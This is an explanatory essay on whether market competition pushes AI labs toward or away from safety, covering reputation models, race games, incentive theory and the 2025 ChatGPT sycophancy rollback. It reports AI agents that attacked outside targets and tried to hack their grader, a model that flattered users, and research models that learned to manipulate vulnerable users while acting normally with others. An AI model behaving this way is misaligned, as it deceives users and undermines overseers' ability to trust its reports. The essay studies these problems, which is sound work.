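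Competition can therefore limit a lab's power while weakening its reason to protect its reputation. How quickly poor testing is discovered matters just as much. In the original case, with no price war, a lab that could hide its poor testing for three years would earn 60 a year. Those earnings would be worth about 149 today, more than the 100 from honest work.

Some features of AI labs fit the model well. Klein and Leffler point out that money a firm can't recover, such as spending on advertising, reassures customers because the firm needs years of further sales to earn it back. Training a frontier model is such an expense. A company with many products also has more to lose if a fault in one leads customers to avoid the others, and Google sells much more than Gemini.

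But the model assumes a firm that expects to be in business for a long time. A lab has few future sales to lose if it is near bankruptcy or thinks the first AGI will settle the contest for good. Klein and Leffler also suggested that government standards may be cheaper than relying on reputation when quality is hard to write into a contract and the short-run gain from deception is large.

### AI as a normal technology

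Narayanan and Kapoor think AI can be as important as electricity and still be "normal", meaning that people and institutions can control it in familiar ways. They expect companies to keep humans in charge mainly for commercial reasons, since poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. They argue that market forces will often give companies enough reason to prevent accidents, and that regulation should fill the gaps.

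They also think adoption filters out AI systems that misbehave, because a system has to do roughly what people want before it is worth much to them. Suppose a robot is told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible, and it breaks traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its owner would shut it down, and nobody would put that system in charge of a factory. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) makes the similar point that if planes crashed all the time, people would stop flying, so we wouldn't see constant crashes.

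Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and became the leader, while two less careful rivals dropped out. Uber gave up its self-driving unit in 2020, two years after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. California suspended the permits of Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis the next year. Narayanan and Kapoor believe poor safety contributed to both failures.

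Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about that, but it is less clear that customers deserve the credit. The people hit by the cars weren't passengers, and a regulator took away Cruise's right to operate. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the role of regulation as small but helpful, which seems to understate it. They offer social media as a counterexample, where market forces arguably failed to bring revenue into line with the public good. Everyone knows which company made a car that hits someone, but researchers still argue about how much a recommendation algorithm contributes to a teenager's depression.

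The journalist Derek Thompson notes that a normal technology can bring monopolies and an early period of "safety chaos" before regulation catches up. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* makes a more fundamental objection. It disputes both that advanced AI will spread slowly and that there are strict limits to how fast it can improve. If it is right, a system could be in charge of important work before its smaller failures give anyone a reason to reject it.

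The adoption filter also works only if the danger comes mostly from customers' use of AI. Amodei describes a 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the "grader" that was evaluating them. The presence of a grader suggests that this was a test or a training run. If so, customers could not have prevented the attack by refusing to buy. It did minimal economic damage, but Amodei fears that a more capable swarm could do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth.

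### Can labs compete on safety?

The "race to the top" that Anthropic hopes for depends on the company's own success. If it can "build carefully and succeed commercially", as Amodei puts it, rivals could copy its precautions purely out of self-interest, for example to keep customers or attract researchers.

Labs did copy some safety practices from one another. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied stronger models to stronger safeguards, OpenAI published its own framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. But the British government had asked the leading labs to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so it's hard to say how much of this was due to competition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found limited evidence on whether such voluntary measures work in the long run.

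Anthropic had more revenue than OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026. That would be good evidence for the race to the top if customers had chosen Claude because Anthropic was careful, but many of them may just like how it writes code. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users and found that Claude was the main assistant for 33% of coding tasks but for only 7% of users overall.

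Amodei no longer relies on competition alone. In the September essay, he commits Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access much like an employee's, a practice rivals could copy. But he also asks governments to require the same of other frontier companies, and says some forms of coordination on the speed of progress would need government support.

### Who pays to make a model safer?

Labs sell much of their AI to other businesses, which build it into their own products. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out who in that chain has a reason to pay for safety. The model has one supplier and several competing business customers, such as travel agencies that use the supplier's AI to answer travelers' questions. They make their decisions in this order:

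1. The supplier decides how much to spend on safety training.
2. Each agency bargains with the supplier over the fee for using the AI.
3. Each agency decides how much extra safety training to pay for itself.
4. The agencies compete for travelers.

An agency's cost for each unit it sells is c = a + b/n^β, where *n* is the amount of safety training data behind its chatbot, *a* is what the unit would cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* is the extra cost of accidents when *n* is 1, and *β* is how quickly more data reduces accidents. If *a* is 10, *b* is 8 and *β* is 0.5, the cost is 18 with one unit of data, 14 with four and 12 with sixteen. Each halving of the accident cost takes four times as much data, so at some point another batch isn't worth buying.

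An agency's own data fits its business better than the supplier's data does, so in the model each example of it helps the agency more. But the supplier's training helps every agency at once.

Tsoy finds that competing agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's joint profit. Suppose an agency pays 5 for extra training, saves 3 on accidents and attracts business worth 4 from other agencies. The agency gains 2, but the industry loses 2 because the business worth 4 only moved between agencies. With five agencies offering fairly similar services (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), Tsoy's formulas imply that a small cut in one agency's costs is worth about 2.3 times as much to that agency as to the industry.

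Spending more on safety training than is best for the industry isn't necessarily wasteful, since travelers also benefit from fewer mistakes. But competition also lowers the agencies' profits, which gives them less reason to invest in anything. Tsoy finds that more competition sometimes reduces total safety training.

The supplier may invest too little. Suppose extra safety training would cost it 7,000 and save its customers 10,000 altogether, for a net gain of 3,000. The supplier has to pay for the training first and bargain over fees afterwards. If it can raise its fees by only half of the saving, it gets 5,000 back and loses 2,000, so it doesn't provide the training.

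The customers could offer to pay in advance. If ten customers would each save 1,000 and each contributed 800, the supplier would receive 8,000, cover its costs of 7,000 and make a profit of 1,000, and every customer would be 200 better off. But if only nine paid, the supplier would still receive 7,200 and go ahead, and the tenth would save 1,000 without paying. If two customers didn't pay, the supplier would receive only 6,400 and would not do the training.

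Tsoy also finds that the supplier invests more when it charges a flat subscription than when it charges by use. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from usage charges. A legal minimum for safety would raise investment in the model, though a very strict one could drive the supplier out of the market.

Tsoy's model covers only lower-impact errors and excludes catastrophic risks. The agencies in it want to prevent accidents because accidents cost them money, through lost reputation or fines. If most of the harm fell on strangers who could not sue, the agencies' loss from an accident, *b*, would be much smaller than the true damage, and they would have much less reason to pay for training.

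### Do buyers reward safety?

Buyers seem willing to pay for privacy. Zou, of the firm Profound, asked people to choose between imaginary subscriptions and estimated that they would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers from reading their conversations. In an experiment described in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), participants bid for a label guaranteeing that their data would not leak, and their average bid was close to the label's value to them under economic theory. But real companies can rarely give such a guarantee, so buyers may pay less for the weaker promises they get.

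Business customers report similar priorities. EY (2026) found that senior American executives accept higher costs and slower rollouts to secure their data, govern autonomous systems and depend less on a single supplier. PYMNTS's *The Best Enterprise AI System Is One CFOs Are Allowed to Use* (2026) observed that a lab's data retention terms can matter more than its benchmark scores.

Companies' behavior is less encouraging. *Companies Are Investing in AI, Despite Trusting It Less* (Mousicos, 2026) reported on a study showing that businesses were still spending heavily on AI despite their doubts about it. Forrester described organizations pulling back from Anthropic's coding tool because of the cost of using it.

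Many businesses also treat safety partly as their own job. In *My Favorite Findings from the AI Security Decisions Report*, Zeltser (2026) describes a survey he and Sounil Yu conducted of more than 300 security professionals. Respondents most often secured AI with general-purpose tools they already had, followed by features built in by AI and cloud providers. This fits Tsoy's picture of customers who invest in safety themselves, but it also means a lab with better safeguards may not win many extra sales.

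Greater trust does not always bring greater market share either. Zou found that among people who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT, 59% trusted Claude more, yet ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of all users. Only 41% of people who knew of Claude but didn't use it put it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76% of its users. Zou concludes that using Claude leads people to trust it, but some of the gap between users and non-users may exist because people who distrust an assistant stop using it or never start.

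Share prices sometimes react strongly to AI failures. Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion of market value in one day in February 2023, after its Bard chatbot made a mistake about a space telescope in an advertisement. But Microsoft had just shown off its own chatbot, and investors were probably worried that Google was falling behind. A fall like that could push a company to hurry as easily as to take care. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Jiang and others, who found that share prices react less to an AI incident when the company had already disclosed that kind of risk.

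### What buyers need to be able to do

Customers can discipline a lab only for faults they can see. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) explains that companies have a reason to spend too little on safety when buyers can't tell how likely a failure is or how much it would cost. Publicity can help. Allmendinger and colleagues point to AI companies that reduced the gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit published those gaps, and to American mines, where injuries fell after operators had to report their safety records in financial filings.

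Market discipline also requires that buyers suffer from the fault themselves. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 AI incidents with what the companies involved had told investors about their risks. The companies' filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to democracy or the news. In one case, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%. Companies only have to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and these harms apparently didn't qualify.

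Finally, buyers have to be able to leave. Four in five of the users Zou surveyed had tried a second assistant, and about 43% regularly used different ones for different tasks. But an assistant becomes harder to give up as it builds up a person's files, preferences and past conversations. Switching can be even harder for businesses. Sweeney (2026), in *Why enterprise AI buyers must demand proof before signing*, complains that suppliers quote a price for buying but don't say what leaving would cost. He recalls a database company that stopped developing software for a type of server in 2011, leaving customers with contracts but no alternative.

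A company whose chatbot invents refund policies can usually see the problem, has to pay for it and can look for another supplier. If a model leaks a bank's records, the bank suffers badly, but it may not find out for months, and by then it may have built many of its systems around the model. When someone uses an image generator to make fake nude pictures of a classmate, the product has done what its user wanted, and the classmate was never a customer. A model that helps a criminal make a biological weapon also does what its user wants at other people's expense, but the victims could number in the millions.

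## Why can competition push labs to go faster than they want?

A catastrophe that killed millions of people would probably ruin the lab responsible too, so even a selfish lab has some reason to be careful. Several lab heads also say they would like everyone to go more slowly. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange from the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Someone asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," Hassabis replied. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

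Statements like these are easy to make, because no lab has to act on them until all the others do. They could still be sincere, since under competition every lab can want all of them to slow down, even though each does better by speeding up.

### A game with two labs

Suppose two labs are trying to build AGI, and the winner gets a prize worth 100. Each decides whether to be careful or fast without knowing the other's choice. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning, but a fast lab beats a careful one 80% of the time. A disaster follows 20% of the time if the winner was fast, and 5% of the time if it was careful. If there is a disaster, the prize is destroyed and both labs lose 60.

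- If both are careful, each has a 47.5% chance (50% × 95%) of winning safely, which is worth 47.5. A 5% chance of losing 60 costs it 3, which leaves 44.5.
- If only one is fast, it wins safely 64% of the time (80% × 80%). The chance of disaster is 17% (80% × 20% plus 20% × 5%), which costs each lab 10.2. The fast lab gets 53.8. The careful lab wins safely 19% of the time, so it gets 8.8.
- If both are fast, each wins safely 40% of the time, and a 20% chance of disaster costs it 12. Each gets 28.

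| What a lab gets | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| If it is careful | 44.5 | 8.8 |
| If it is fast | 53.8 | 28 |

A lab does better by going fast whatever its rival does, so both go fast. Each then gets a payoff of 28 instead of the 44.5 it would get if both were careful, and the chance of disaster is four times as high. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The fear of being left behind matters more here than the hope of getting ahead, because going fast adds 19.2 to a lab's payoff against a fast rival but only 9.3 against a careful one.

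The labs would behave differently if they stood to lose more from a disaster. If each lab would lose *D*, a fast lab facing a careful one gets 64 − 0.17*D*, and two careful labs get 47.5 − 0.05*D* each. These are equal when *D* is 137.5. Above that, two careful labs will stay careful, since neither gains by speeding up alone. But *D* leaves out the harm to everyone else. A company can't lose more than it has, so a disaster that cost the world trillions could still cost the lab too little to make it slow down.

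Even a large *D* may not slow down labs that start out fast. A lab with a fast rival gets 40 − 0.2*D* by going fast and 19 − 0.17*D* by being careful, so it keeps going fast until *D* passes 700. If *D* is 300, two careful labs get 32.5 each, while two fast ones lose 20 each. But a lab that slowed down alone would lose 32, and one that dropped out while its rival carried on at full speed would lose 60. Each lab therefore stays in the race, even though both would be better off if it were cancelled.

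### Where the race models began

Most formal work on AI races goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In their model, each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team whose skill minus safety is highest builds the AI, and the chance of avoiding disaster equals that team's safety level. Winning safely is worth 1 to a team, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for "enmity". At an enmity of 1, a team thinks losing to a safe rival is as bad as a disaster, and at 0 it doesn't mind who wins.

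Suppose two teams know each other's skill, and one leads by 0.2. If the leader chooses safety *s*, meaning its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins, the follower can overtake it by choosing *s* − 0.2. The follower's expected utility is then *s* − 0.2, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it lets the leader win, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The follower will overtake if *s* is more than 0.2/*e*, so the leader can't choose a higher safety level than that and still win. With an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. With an enmity of 0.4, the chance falls to 50%, and at 0.2 or less the leader can be completely safe.

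A bigger lead also makes the race safer in this model. Armstrong and colleagues found that adding teams can increase the danger, and so can giving teams more information about each other's skill. A team that learns its rival is close behind has a reason to take fewer safety precautions.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies a similar model to companies and suggests that a company might prefer a rival's victory to a disaster because being first isn't such a big advantage, or because a disaster would threaten the wider economy. OpenAI's Charter contains an unusual promise to act like a lab with low enmity and "stop competing with and start assisting" another project that comes close to AGI first (quoted in Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). The promise covers only a project that shares OpenAI's values and takes safety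 seriously, so it has little effect if OpenAI doesn't think any rival qualifies.

### How many labs are too many?

An extra competitor usually benefits customers in an ordinary market, but *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), by the political economists Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, concludes that an extra AGI firm reduces the industry's spending on safety. In the paper's model, firms divide scarce resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of being first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but slows the firm down. An extra firm divides the same pool of resources into smaller parts, and every firm then spends a larger share of its part on speed.

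Once the number of firms passes a critical level, the danger has grown so much that each firm expects to lose rather than gain from achieving AGI, but the firms race anyway. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's school of public policy, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it was in the market, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. The two labs that lost 20 each were in the same position.

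More money per firm always brings AGI sooner in this model. When there are fewer firms than the critical number, each can spend some of the extra money on safety and the risk falls, but when there are more, the risk rises. Restricting every lab's computing power could therefore increase the risk in an industry with only two or three labs.

In the model, labs also have a selfish reason to ask for regulation. A rule that binds every firm reduces the pressure to skimp on safety, so a lab can want such a rule and still spend billions on going faster until then. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues think a single firm could also help by convincingly committing to go slowly, because its rivals should then slow down too.

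### When can rivals slow down without a government?

The two labs in the first game choose once and can't react to each other, which may make their position look more hopeless than it is. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing isn't in a country's own interest, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race too. If a rival would copy whatever a lab did, the lab would in effect be choosing between 44.5 and 28, so it would be careful.

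*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, slower than a firm at full speed. Only when the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge can a disaster strike, which could happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. "Pacing" means that both firms advance only as fast as safety knowledge does.

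Take a firm whose profit grows by 10% for each year that it runs at full speed, and shrinks by 6% for each year that its rival does. Safety advances at half of full speed, and the risk of disaster is the same however far the firms get ahead of safety. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas then give two thresholds, at 2% and 5% a year:

- **Below 2%, the firms can't sustain pacing.** Two firms that race together gain about 2% a year in extra profit growth, half of the difference between 10% and 6%, and that outweighs the risk.
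- **Between 2% and 5%, they may pace or race.** Both would be better off pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to race no matter what.
- **Above 5%, permanent racing breaks down.** The firm in front would give up at most 5% a year of its own growth by slowing down, half of 10%, so it gains from slowing for a while even if its rival does not.

Labs go faster than they want only when the risk is in the middle range. At lower risks they race because racing is profitable, and the harm falls on outsiders, whose deaths or losses aren't counted in either firm's profits. Someone who thinks there is a 1% yearly risk of a disaster that would kill a billion people would still want the labs to slow down, but the labs would not agree.

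The middle range is more hopeful than the prisoner's dilemma. If the firms can see each other and react at once, they can sustain pacing whenever both prefer it to racing, because each knows that speeding up would start a race. But they can also get stuck racing, because a firm that slows down alone can end up worse off. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing immediately.

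Secrecy makes pacing harder. Labs often have stronger models internally than the ones they have released, so a lab could speed up and build a lead before its rivals noticed. Fudenberg and Koh find that in the middle range, firms can keep pacing only if rivals would notice soon enough. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about rivals increases the danger, but their result differs because teams in their model choose only once. Knowing that a rival is close tempts a team to hurry, and the team has no later chance to respond if the rival hurries.

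Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* models a race in which a firm that stops can't restart, and adds the possibility that a rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop. If each firm thinks this is likely enough, they race until disaster strikes, even if both are rational. When trust is moderate, better monitoring can at first make things worse, because each firm prefers to keep racing until it sees the other stop.

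In these models, financial pressure matters because it makes firms impatient. When the danger grows as labs get further ahead of safety, the worst of it comes later, so firms that care less about future profits are more likely to race. A lab that must raise money within months has good reason to prioritize the next quarter over the next decade. Fast progress in safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms then give up less growth by pacing.

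### How much of the hurry comes from wanting to win?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to work out how much each motive contributes. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each decide how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Going slower gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate. The labs compete for a commercial prize that is easier to win by arriving earlier, but a catastrophe at any lab wipes out what all of them hoped to earn.

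A lab will accept another month of delay only if the delay reduces the danger by enough. Gan calls the reduction it demands a "hurdle", and for each of *N* labs it is:

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Here *r* is the monthly discount rate, *π* is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to earn, and *κ* is how strongly a head start affects the odds of winning. With three labs, Gan uses 0.25% for *r*, 50% for *π* and 7.5% for *κ*. The hurdle is then 8.25% a month, of which 0.25 percentage points come from wanting profits sooner, 0.5 from each lab counting only a third of the danger its own speed adds, and 7.5 from the contest for the prize. If the labs agreed on one speed to maximize their joint profit, the contest would drop out and the hurdle would be only 0.25%.

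Racing labs finish the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they move at a common speed, it takes 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. If the labs race separately but the prize goes to one of them at random, the chance is 12%, so removing the contest closes 91% of the gap between 75% and 6%. But if each lab first has to count all of the danger it adds, the chance falls to 33% with the contest still in place, and removing the contest then closes only the remaining 39% of the gap. The contest's share depends on this order because the two motives multiply each other's effects, so Gan averages the two results and attributes about 65% of the gap to the contest.

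These figures illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and with a starting risk of 25% the contest's average share falls to 44%. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on research, and then chose *κ* to produce that result. This method therefore attributes to the contest whatever the other two motives can't explain, which would include any haste caused by labs underestimating the danger.

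Adding labs to Gan's model makes the race faster, even though each new lab brings its own computing power:

| Number of labs | Computing power spent on research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

These results assume that an extra lab doesn't add danger simply by existing. When Gan assumes instead that every lab adds its own danger, total risk still rises as the number of labs grows from one to five.

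Gan is less optimistic than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues about what one careful lab can achieve. If one of the three labs slows almost to a stop, the other two cut their research only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, and this drop is about a quarter of what a common speed would bring. Extra safety work also achieves less than it seems to, because the labs respond by racing harder. When every lab has to raise its safety work from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the risk falls only to 53.6%.

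If every lab immediately published everything it learned about making models more capable, no lab could get ahead, and the labs in Gan's analysis would slow to the common speed on their own. Real labs publish late and keep some findings private, so they can still gain some lead and still have some reason to race.

### Does cheaper computing make the race safer?

Suppliers' loans and guarantees can make computing power cheaper for a lab. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models how the price of computing power affects safety. Each lab buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning is its share of the labs' total performance, and a disaster harms every lab. In the model, better-performing systems can also be harder to make safe.

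Suppose a lab's odds of avoiding a disaster are 4 to 1, or 80%. Computing gets cheaper, and the lab uses four times as much for both safety and performance. Its performance doubles, and its odds would double to 8 to 1 if the system were no harder to make safe. If doubling the performance makes safety four times as hard, the odds fall to 2 to 1, or 67%. If it makes safety only 1.4 times as hard, they improve to about 5.7 to 1, or 85%. Jensen and colleagues find that for identical labs, more expensive computing improves safety only in cases like the one where the odds fall, and nobody knows which case describes AGI.

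They also find that subsidizing one lab can work if the subsidy is large enough. A lab so far ahead that nobody can catch it has no need to hurry and can use its cheap computing for safety. A small subsidy, though, can make things worse. When better performance makes safety much harder, it is safer to subsidize the leader than to help a weaker lab catch up, because a close race encourages both to neglect safety. Subsidizing the more safety-conscious lab helps if it is much more safety-conscious than its rivals, but often backfires if it is only slightly more so.

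### Do labs want profit, or to be first?

The prize in the two-lab game doesn't have to be money. The labs would still go fast if it were a Nobel Prize or military superiority, so a government laboratory with no shareholders could be in as much of a hurry as OpenAI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies a race model to the United States and China, and argues that fear of coming second leads both to undervalue waiting. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind a rival country.

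The labs' goals do matter, though, because money is easy to share. Suppose the two labs agree to split the prize equally, whichever of them wins. If both are careful, each still gets 44.5. If one goes fast, each gets half the prize only if there is no disaster, which has an 83% chance, and loses 10.2 from the risk, for a net of 31.3. If both go fast, each gets 28. Under this agreement, a lab does better by being careful whatever its rival does, so neither has a reason to race.

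That works only for labs that want profit. Suppose 70 of the 100 is the glory or power of having built AGI, which only the winner can have, and the labs share the other 30. Going fast against a careful rival is then worth about 47, compared with 44.5 for being careful, so both labs go fast again.

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks the heads of the labs mostly want to be first. His *The correct model of AI CEO behavior* (2026) draws on a forthcoming book by the journalist Kevin Roose about the rivalry between Amodei, Altman and Musk. According to Cowen, each already has plenty of money and believes the others can't be trusted with very powerful AI, so each sincerely thinks the world would be better off if his own company won. They worry about safety too, but less than they worry about somebody else getting there first. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, this is a high level of enmity that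 doesn't depend on greed.

Alexander (2026) points out in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that the leaders who warn about AI were giving the same warnings before they had AI companies, so it is hard to believe they invented the danger to sell a product. It also means they took the danger seriously and entered the race anyway, as one would expect of people who trusted themselves more than their rivals.

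Cowen recommends watching how much labs spend on computing power, and that spending kept growing during the talk of a pause. It is good evidence of whether labs are slowing down, but not of whether they want to, since both labs in the two-lab game go fast even though both would prefer a slower race.

Cowen's account is also about the labs' leaders, but most of the money for frontier models comes from outside investors, who mostly hope for a profit. Even if Altman and Amodei cared only about being first, commercial funding would let them go much faster than donations would.

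### Is a close race a good thing?

Cowen would like all the main labs, including Google and Meta, to "roughly tie for first place" in a market that stays highly competitive. The race models mostly suggest that this would be riskier. Risk rises with the number of labs in Gan's model and in that of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, and a clear leader can take more safety precautions in Armstrong's and Jensen's models. A lab also gains more from speed when the race is close. By Gan's formula, a month's head start adds about 1.9 percentage points to the chance of winning for one of two evenly matched labs, but only about 1.2 points for a lab that already has an 80% chance.

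But these models mostly measure the risk of a catastrophe on the way to AGI and leave out what the winner does next. If a careful lab built AGI safely and then used it to dominate everyone else, that would still count as a success worth 100 in the two-lab game. A tie would leave several companies able to check one another. Someone who fears a dictatorship more than an accident could reasonably accept Cowen's tie along with some extra risk of an accident, though that extra risk could be large, judging by Gan's figures.

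Labs that were sure of a tie would also have nothing to race for. The danger of a crowded market depends on how much a lead is worth, and Gan's results are very sensitive to this. When a head start matters half as much, three labs take 29.4 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. A head start matters less when customers can easily switch to a later, better model. Most people who use AI assistants have already tried more than one.

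A lab that expects to sell software to accountants for decades can usually launch a few months after a competitor without much harm to its business. Leaders who think the first AGI will decide who holds power in the world would find the same delay unacceptable, even if they got a share of the winner's profits.

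## What happens to research and products when revenue comes first?

Commercial pressure can change what a lab works on, as well as how fast it works. A lab can count its users every day and its revenue every month, but it may take years to find out whether a safety research project was any good.

### Paying for the work that shows up in the numbers

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* why so many employers pay a flat wage even when they could pay by results. One of their examples is a plan to pay teachers according to test scores. Teachers would probably work harder at teaching the tested skills, but they might spend less time on curiosity or creative thinking, which the tests don't cover.

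In their model, a worker divides attention between two tasks, and the employer can measure only one of them. A bonus for the measured task makes the worker do more of it, partly by doing less of the other. If the worker doesn't mind risk, the best bonus for each hour of measured work is

*V*₁ − *kV*₂

Here *V*₁ is the value to the employer of an hour of measured work, *V*₂ is the value of an hour of unmeasured work, and *k* is the number of hours of unmeasured work the worker gives up for each extra hour of measured work. Say an hour of product work is worth 10 to a lab, an hour of safety work is worth 16, and each extra hour of product work displaces half an hour of safety work. The best bonus is then 2 an hour. If each extra hour of product work displaced 0.7 hours of safety work, the formula would give −1.2, and the lab should discourage product work even though each hour is worth 10.

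When a job includes an essential task that can't be measured, the employer does best to pay no bonus for the task that can. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount of work for a flat wage and divide it however the employer asks. Imagine a team whose value to a lab is its product hours multiplied by its safety hours, since neither is much use without the other. On a salary, the team works 20 hours on each, for a value of 400. With a bonus for attracting users, it works 50 hours, all on the product, and its value falls to 0. If conscience led the team to spend 5 of those 50 hours on safety, its value would be 225. The usage figures would look excellent because product work would have more than doubled, but the team would be worth 44% less than it was on salary.

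Like employers, a lab's investors and customers reward the results they can see, which are revenue and how well the product works today.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving measurable tasks to one person and unmeasurable ones to another, and paying the two in different ways. Labs do something like this when they set up separate safety teams. But those teams still share a budget and computing power with the rest of the lab, and the executives who divide these up answer to investors.

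Paying staff in shares might also help, because a share price depends on profits far into the future. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that people who own an asset have a reason to look after it. They use this to explain why fast-food chains let franchise holders keep at least 90% of sales, but typically pay no bonus to the managers of company-owned restaurants. But a researcher with shares gains from safety work only if investors can tell that it was good and it prevents harm that the company would have had to pay for.

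### The update that made ChatGPT flatter people

The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is a well-documented case of a measured goal displacing an unmeasured one. After a model's basic training, OpenAI has it write answers, scores them using several "reward signals", and adjusts the model to write more answers like the ones that scored well. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. The new model validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

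Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery, its other automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. OpenAI sided with the users and finished releasing the update on a Friday. It changed the model's instructions late on Sunday to reduce the flattery, and began restoring the old version on Monday. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", in a passage quoted in the programmer Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

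Thumbs-up ratings don't measure revenue, and a nonprofit lab that trained on them could have made the same mistake. But a company has a special reason to trust approval ratings, because happy users come back. In *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (2025), Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries of the New York Times reported that users in the trial were more likely to return daily to the flattering version. They also reported that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT warned staff of intense competition, in a message that linked to a goal of increasing daily users 5% by the end of the year.

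Early release did expose the flattery within three days, and showed OpenAI how many people relied on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. The company promised to treat behavior problems in a model as a reason to block a launch, even when user trials look good.

But it is hard to credit customers as a group with the model's withdrawal, because the ones in the trial had approved of the model. OpenAI withdrew it because of public criticism, and a model that flattered people slightly less obviously might have stayed in use. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users missed the old model's warmth that OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back for paying customers.

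### Does training on approval cause flattery?

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) examined the human ratings that labs use in training. People were more likely to prefer an answer that matched their own views, and they sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. These results suggest that training a model to score well with such raters can reward some flattery even if nobody intends it.

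Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested a more extreme case in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training models directly on the approval of simulated users. The models learned to manipulate users who were easy to manipulate, even when they made up only 2% of all users. The models behaved normally with the other 98%, so a company that checked average behavior could easily have missed the manipulation. Real people may react differently from simulated ones, and labs combine user ratings with other signals, as OpenAI did.

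In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again. If this preference holds outside the experiment, a lab that removes flattery could lose customers to a lab that keeps it. Some of the harm falls on the other person in the conflict, who isn't the lab's customer.

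### Advertising arrives in ChatGPT

A company that sells advertising earns more when people use its product more. OpenAI had planned to introduce ads earlier, but on December 2, 2025, it declared a "code red" and told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay* (2026) reports that this postponed ads, agents for shopping and health, and a personal assistant called Pulse. In that case, OpenAI put off quick revenue because it feared losing users to rivals.

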